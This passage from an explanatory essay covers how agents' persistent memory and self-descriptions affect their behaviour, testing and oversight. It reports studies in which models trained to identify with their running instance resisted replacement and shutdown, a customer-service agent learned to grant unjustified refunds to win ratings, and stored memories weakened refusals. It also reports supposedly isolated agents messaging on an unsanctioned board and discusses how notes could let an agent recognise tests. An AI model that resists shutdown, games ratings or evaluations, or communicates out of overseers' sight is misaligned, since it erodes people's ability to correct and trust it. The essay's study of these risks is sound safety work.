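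Measuring drift in an agent's behaviour requires comparing it with the agent's normal variation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same model with the same stored text. Suppose the payments company gives its old model the same 20 test cases twice, and the model's decisions differ on two of them. If the new model, with the same file and notes, disagrees with the old one on three cases, that is little evidence of drift, but if it disagrees on nine, the agent has probably changed, even though nobody edited its description.

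The same paper proposes running the agent without its persona and memories to show how much of its behaviour depends on them. It recommends using fixed correct answers or an independent judge rather than the agent's own assessment, which may be too optimistic. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* describes a simpler check, in which software asks the agent a set of questions, turns the answers into a short code and raises an alarm if the code differs too much from the original. A developer could set the alarm's threshold by running the unchanged agent several times first.

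### What "I" refers to

A self-description can also specify what the model means by "I", which might be the weights, the current session or something else. The choice affects what counts as a loss, because ending a session destroys an agent defined as the session but leaves one defined as the weights intact.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether such definitions change what a model tries to protect. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions, which identified the model with its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated only what "I" refers to and when it would stop existing. Claude Opus 5 checked that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

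The models then made choices in hypothetical situations. In some, an operator proposed a change and left the decision to the model. In another, the model had to choose three of six things to carry over to a second deployment. One of the six was its conversation history and stored memories. The table gives averages across the five models, calculated from the paper's results for each.

| Choice | Original models | Trained to identify with the running instance | Trained on the other four definitions |
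|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to let a new process replace the current one | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Refused to hand over its memories and lose them | 43% | 67% | 15% |
| Kept its history and memories among the three | 38% | 82% | 51% |
| Ranked its history and memories first | 22% | 57% | 12% |
| Agreed to let an identical copy take over | 47% | 11% | 82% |

The training changed what the models protected rather than simply making them resist everything. Models that identified with their weights usually agreed to shut down if an identical copy would continue, whereas those that identified with their running instance almost always refused and never accepted an identical copy as themselves.

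The results behind these averages vary by model. Refusals to end the process rose in four of the models but fell from 100% to 22% in Google's Gemma 4. One of the original models, gpt-oss, often declined to answer, which makes its figures less reliable. Hao and Ho's text gives different gains for the history and memories, 45 points for ranking them first and 32 for keeping them. It describes these as gains over the original models, but the individual results match those numbers only when compared with the other trained versions. The gains over the original models are 34 points for ranking them first and 45 for keeping them.

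The models' choice to prioritize keeping stored memories is surprising because it goes beyond what the training text implied. According to that text, the model ends when its process ends, even if somebody preserves its context, so carrying the memories over to a new process wouldn't keep this "self" alive.

Hao and Ho fine-tuned their models, and they didn't test whether the same statements would have this effect if the scaffold loaded them from a file. They cite Douglas and others (2026), who defined the model's self through system prompts and argue that these definitions can change behaviour as much as changing its goals can. A system prompt is closer to a self-description file than fine-tuning is, but Douglas and others didn't test text that an agent retrieves from its own store. Hao and Ho's results also all come from choices in imagined situations, where no model could actually protect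 anything.

The payments company can take a simple precaution when wording the file, since it will eventually need to delete old notes or replace the model again. An agent that reads "You are your notes and your current session" might be less willing to cooperate with those changes. "These notes record the work of the payments team's coding agent" gives it the same practical information without implying that it would lose part of itself. The company could compare the two wordings by asking the agent, under each one, to approve the deletion of a test set of notes.

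## What persistent memory changes for testing and oversight

If the payments company compares two wordings of its self-description file, the result applies to the agent with the notes it has that day. Most safety tests also examine a model at a single point in time, often before it has any notes. These results may not last, because the memory store changes with every session even though the weights stay fixed. By the fourteenth month, the coding agent is acting on 1,000 notes that didn't exist when its developer tested the model.

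### Safety before and after memory builds up

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent's accumulated memory can change its response to harmful requests. The researchers used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes general strategies based on its past attempts, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and collecting strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In a third version, they kept the strategies and added to the prompt that the memories were only for reference and that the agent had to decide independently.

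| | No memory | With its strategies | With its strategies, "for reference only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Nobody had attacked the agent or planted anything in its memory. But the agent without memory also had less text about coding in its context, so the comparison can't show whether the lessons caused the change or whether any long text about programming would have done the same.

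In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues used stored records of past actions and the ratings they received. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which the action with the best past ratings was wrong for the new request. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, the unsafe rate averaged 71.8% with these records and was zero without them. Telling the models that the records were "for reference only" lowered the average to 51.4%.

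They also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten queries, but the case suggests that a test at round 50 could have missed a serious change ten rounds later.

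*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how user feedback affects nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered three related questions in a row using a store of correct and misleading memories, and the software added each answer to it. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. On questions asking for advice, the paper's individual results average 76%, 78% and 75% unsafe answers over the three rounds without this feedback, and 76%, 84% and 86% with it.

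Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate in the first round was 67% with memories and 27% without them. On tasks that used tools, however, the two models that Xie and colleagues tested both ways did about as badly without memory as with it. Without the no-memory tests, someone could easily have blamed all of those models' failures on the memory store.

### Repeating the same test as the store grows

A rising number of mistakes over several months may only mean that the work has become harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw violations accumulate on real emails from the energy company Enron, both for agents with memory and for one without. They therefore saved a copy of the memory store after every 200 messages and tested each copy with the same 40 messages. The software didn't save the tests to memory, so they couldn't affect later results.

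The main experiments covered an assistant at a medical practice and another at a university, with about 4,000 synthetic messages each. An agent's answer counted as a violation only if it was unsafe with memory, the agent answered safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from the memory store. For example, an agent might reveal one patient's treatment to another patient.

Violation rates generally rose as the memory store grew. They reached about 30–50% with systems that searched widely through old memories, but often stayed at 10–20% with one that favoured recent messages. Reordering the messages didn't remove the trend, so the content of the memories mattered more than their order.

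Al-Tawaha and colleagues used messages that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents fail at work. The language model that judged the answers was also too strict. A person checked the 161 violations it had blamed on memory and found that only 81 were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the model's errors don't depend on the size of the store and so can't explain the trend. This is less certain for cases in which the model mistook a user's own data for someone else's, since a larger store contains more data to confuse.

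In their other experiment, agents on OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, had a note from an earlier session on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note carelessly would expose credentials. These were unique fakes that software could detect, so the experiment needed no judge. The researchers kept the note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work.

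Exposure became more common as the store grew in all seven combinations of model and program tested. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4. Haiku's rate rose most steeply and Opus's least. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of the 20 jobs) and 30% on SecLaw (six of the 20). No agent flagged the problem. The payments company's coding agent would write 20,000 tokens of notes in about three weeks.

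A developer needs many more than 20 cases to detect small changes. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, the developer needs more than 400 cases at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The payments company could run a short test every month and run the long one only for a new model or permission.

### Records that could reveal a test

An agent's notes might also help it distinguish a test from real work. Suppose the company tests every month whether the agent will turn off a consistency check at a stranger's request, and always uses an invented service called *northgate*. If the agent once writes "The northgate request was a drill", a search for that name during the next test will return the note. An empty store could also reveal the test if the agent reads about fourteen months of notes in its instructions but finds none.

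Recognising a test can mean several things. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between a model thinking that a question looks like a benchmark item and a model thinking that it is being evaluated. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies agents that must balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, also counts reasoning about what is being scored or rewarded as recognising a test. Both papers label the model's written reasoning, so they miss anything the model recognises without writing it down.

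The refund experiment showed that an agent can learn from its store which behaviour gets a high score. But none of these studies gave an agent a record of an earlier test and measured whether it recognised the next one. The claim that an agent could do so is an inference from evidence that agents retrieve and follow their notes. A developer could check it by running the same test with and without the record. Search logs would also show whether the record reached the agent's context, but no such log exists when a model recognises a test from its training data.

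Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran tests on a copy of the store and discarded anything the agent wrote, which keeps records of the tests out of the real store. This works only if the agent can't leave notes elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A shared store can arise without anyone designing it, so an overseer should check every place where one session can write and another can read, including log files and code comments.

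### Herd's argument about memory and alignment

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives a general reason to expect an agent's behaviour to change. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but can't learn on the job. Such a person is hard to employ for most office work, so Herd expects companies to give their agents memory.

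An agent with memory can keep its conclusions, and some conclusions change how it applies its goals, much as a child who learns how meat is made may become a vegetarian. In Herd's example, an agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest to people concludes that some AI systems or animals count as people too. Once it stores that belief, it may apply the same values very differently in every later session.

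Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent this without also preventing useful learning. He doesn't claim the changes must be harmful, since reflection could also make an agent's values more coherent in a good way. The early signs he cites are anecdotes about chatbots that he hadn't checked in detail, and he called for experiments. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a worse possibility, in which memory updates lead an initially aligned AI to work consistently against its developers.

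The experiments described above support part of Herd's argument. Stored experience changed what agents did, and in the refund case a single event seems to have been enough. But none of the experiments found an agent that had adopted a new view of who counts as a person. "Refunds get good ratings" is a belief about how to succeed, and it can change an agent's behaviour without changing its values.

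The strongest reply to Herd is that people can read an agent's written conclusions, compare them with earlier ones, and correct or delete them. Nobody can do this with a belief stored in a model's weights. Han and colleagues' survey supports this contrast, rating external memory highest for provenance, permissions and deletion logs. A developer can also remove a note from a copy of the store and see whether the agent acts differently. The reply is limited, though, because Herd's argument includes agents that learn through fine-tuning, which puts new beliefs into the weights.

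### Versions, permissions and rollback

How well the reply works for written memory depends on the controls around the store. For agents that run on its servers, Anthropic lets developers make a shared store read-only while keeping each user's own store writable. Developers can also use an audit log to trace each memory to the agent and session it came from, restore earlier versions of a file, and redact text from its history.

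The payments company could put the agent's role and the rule about asking a service's owner in a read-only store. The agent would still write its ordinary notes freely. For claims about its abilities or permissions, it could propose an edit, and a person would see the old and new lines side by side before approving it. Approving every note would mean reading about 71 a month, so the company might require approval only for notes that affect what the agent is allowed to do.

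Rollback restores text, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken. It can also remove good notes. If the company restored the whole store to its end-of-March state to remove a bad lesson, it would lose the April note with the new date for the rollback script. Restoring only one file avoids that, but notes in other files may still carry the bad lesson's influence, as Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description suggested.

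Redacting a customer's details from the history protects the customer, but it may also remove evidence needed to explain what the agent did. The log can still record who removed the text, when, and why.

Agents can correct some misleading memories themselves. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for rewriting such memories and, for questions asking for advice, web search. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate on those questions fell from 67% to 19%, although web search may explain part of the improvement. When users rewarded risky answers, the rate rose to 30% by the third round.

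### What remains after deletion

Suppose the coding agent's note 340 gives the wrong duration for a migration, and the company deletes it. The agent had already used the note to write "I underestimate migrations (because of notes 112, 340 and 671)". That sentence stays in the store and cites a deleted note.

Such derived memories are common. In one run on the LoCoMo conversations, *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 memories that a model had written from 2,795 messages. A model can also use one memory to write another, so a detail may pass from a message into a fact and then into a summary. Deleting the message leaves the fact and the summary in place. The storage software may keep further copies in backups, old index files and unused parts of the database. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0's software writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

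*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which only the raw records were deleted. Summaries still contained the key facts, which left a residue of 0.20 with Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini in the worst-affected layer of memory. A running session can also hold copies. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record had no effect on leaks because the information was still in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache.

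Asking an agent to forget something may not remove it from memory. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that most such requests never changed the memory store. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 had an efficacy score of 8.5. A-MEM, which can rewrite a related note when a request arrives, scored 33.0. A simple retrieval system stored the request like any other message, which added another record about the subject it was supposed to forget.

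The usual remedy is to record where each memory came from. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) links every summary and reflection to its sources. When someone deletes a source, software follows the links to the memories that used it and keeps any that other sources still support. A blocklist prevents deleted memories from coming back. The coding agent's software could then find the sentence that cites note 340 and have the agent rewrite it from the remaining evidence.

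This approach can require little recomputation. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, a method that tracked these dependencies removed all the measured leaks while recomputing 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. But it only covers links the software records. If the agent reads note 340 and later repeats the note's claim in an unrelated note without citing it, the software won't find the copy.

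The right kind of deletion also depends on its purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every old version but normally leaves outdated ones out of searches. This lets an auditor check which version was current in March, but it doesn't meet a customer's request to have their data erased.

### Readable notes can have unexpected effects

Even someone who reads every note may not be able to predict what the agent will do. In the credentials experiment, agents became more likely to follow the risky note after other notes were added, even though the risky note itself stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the extra notes diluted the agents' attention to safety or made credentials seem routine, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

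An agent may also draw a harmful conclusion from several harmless records. In another case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, according to two emails, one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the emails.

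Correct memories about a user can also cause problems. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases designed to reveal these problems. The median model failed 53% of the cases where it should have left an unrelated memory out of its answer, and 97% of the cases where stored memories could reinforce the user's biases.

Developers therefore have to measure a memory's effect. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes counterfactual memory regret, which compares how well an agent does later tasks with a clean store and with an edited one. If one of the coding agent's 1,000 notes causes a failure, a developer can find it in about ten rounds by removing half the notes, checking whether the failure goes away, and repeating this with the half that contains the cause. This may not work if the failure only occurs when two notes are present together,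 and 1,000 notes form 499,500 possible pairs.

A less demanding option is to check what a search returns before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and facts in the request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97% of the violations at the medical practice and 98% at the university. Its reported scores imply that roughly half its alarms were false, so it would be better suited to triggering a second check than an automatic block.

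### A self-model the agent can read but not rewrite

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a stricter design for information about the agent itself. The agent stores a self-model covering its identity, goals, abilities, permissions and history. Before each task, software gives the language model the relevant parts, with links to the evidence. The model can interpret these parts and propose changes, but only separate services can write the official values.

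The agent's identity comes from a signed file, its permissions from a policy system it can't edit, its history from logs that reveal tampering, and estimates of its ability from verified results. Yang suggests making these estimates with a beta distribution, by adding actual successes and failures to assumed starting counts, much like the estimate for the coding agent's first migrations to a new provider.

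When the model changes, the software would treat the old estimates as less certain or retest them. Keeping one set of tests hidden and updating another based on real failures would make it harder for the agent to prepare for its evaluations.

Yang's paper has no implementation or experiment, so there is no direct evidence that the whole design works, though other studies indirectly support some parts of it. The agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed their failures, and Kim and Moon's models predicted their own accuracy less well than a simple program did. Both findings are good reasons not to let an agent write its own results and ability estimates. Neither study tested whether locking a self-model makes an agent safer.

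The design also lets the agent learn ordinary lessons, which it must do to be useful. The customer service agent that began granting refunds had learned that refunds brought better ratings, and it could have learned this even with its identity and permissions locked. A refund limit in the payment software would have reduced the cost, but the agent would still have tried to use refunds to get better ratings.
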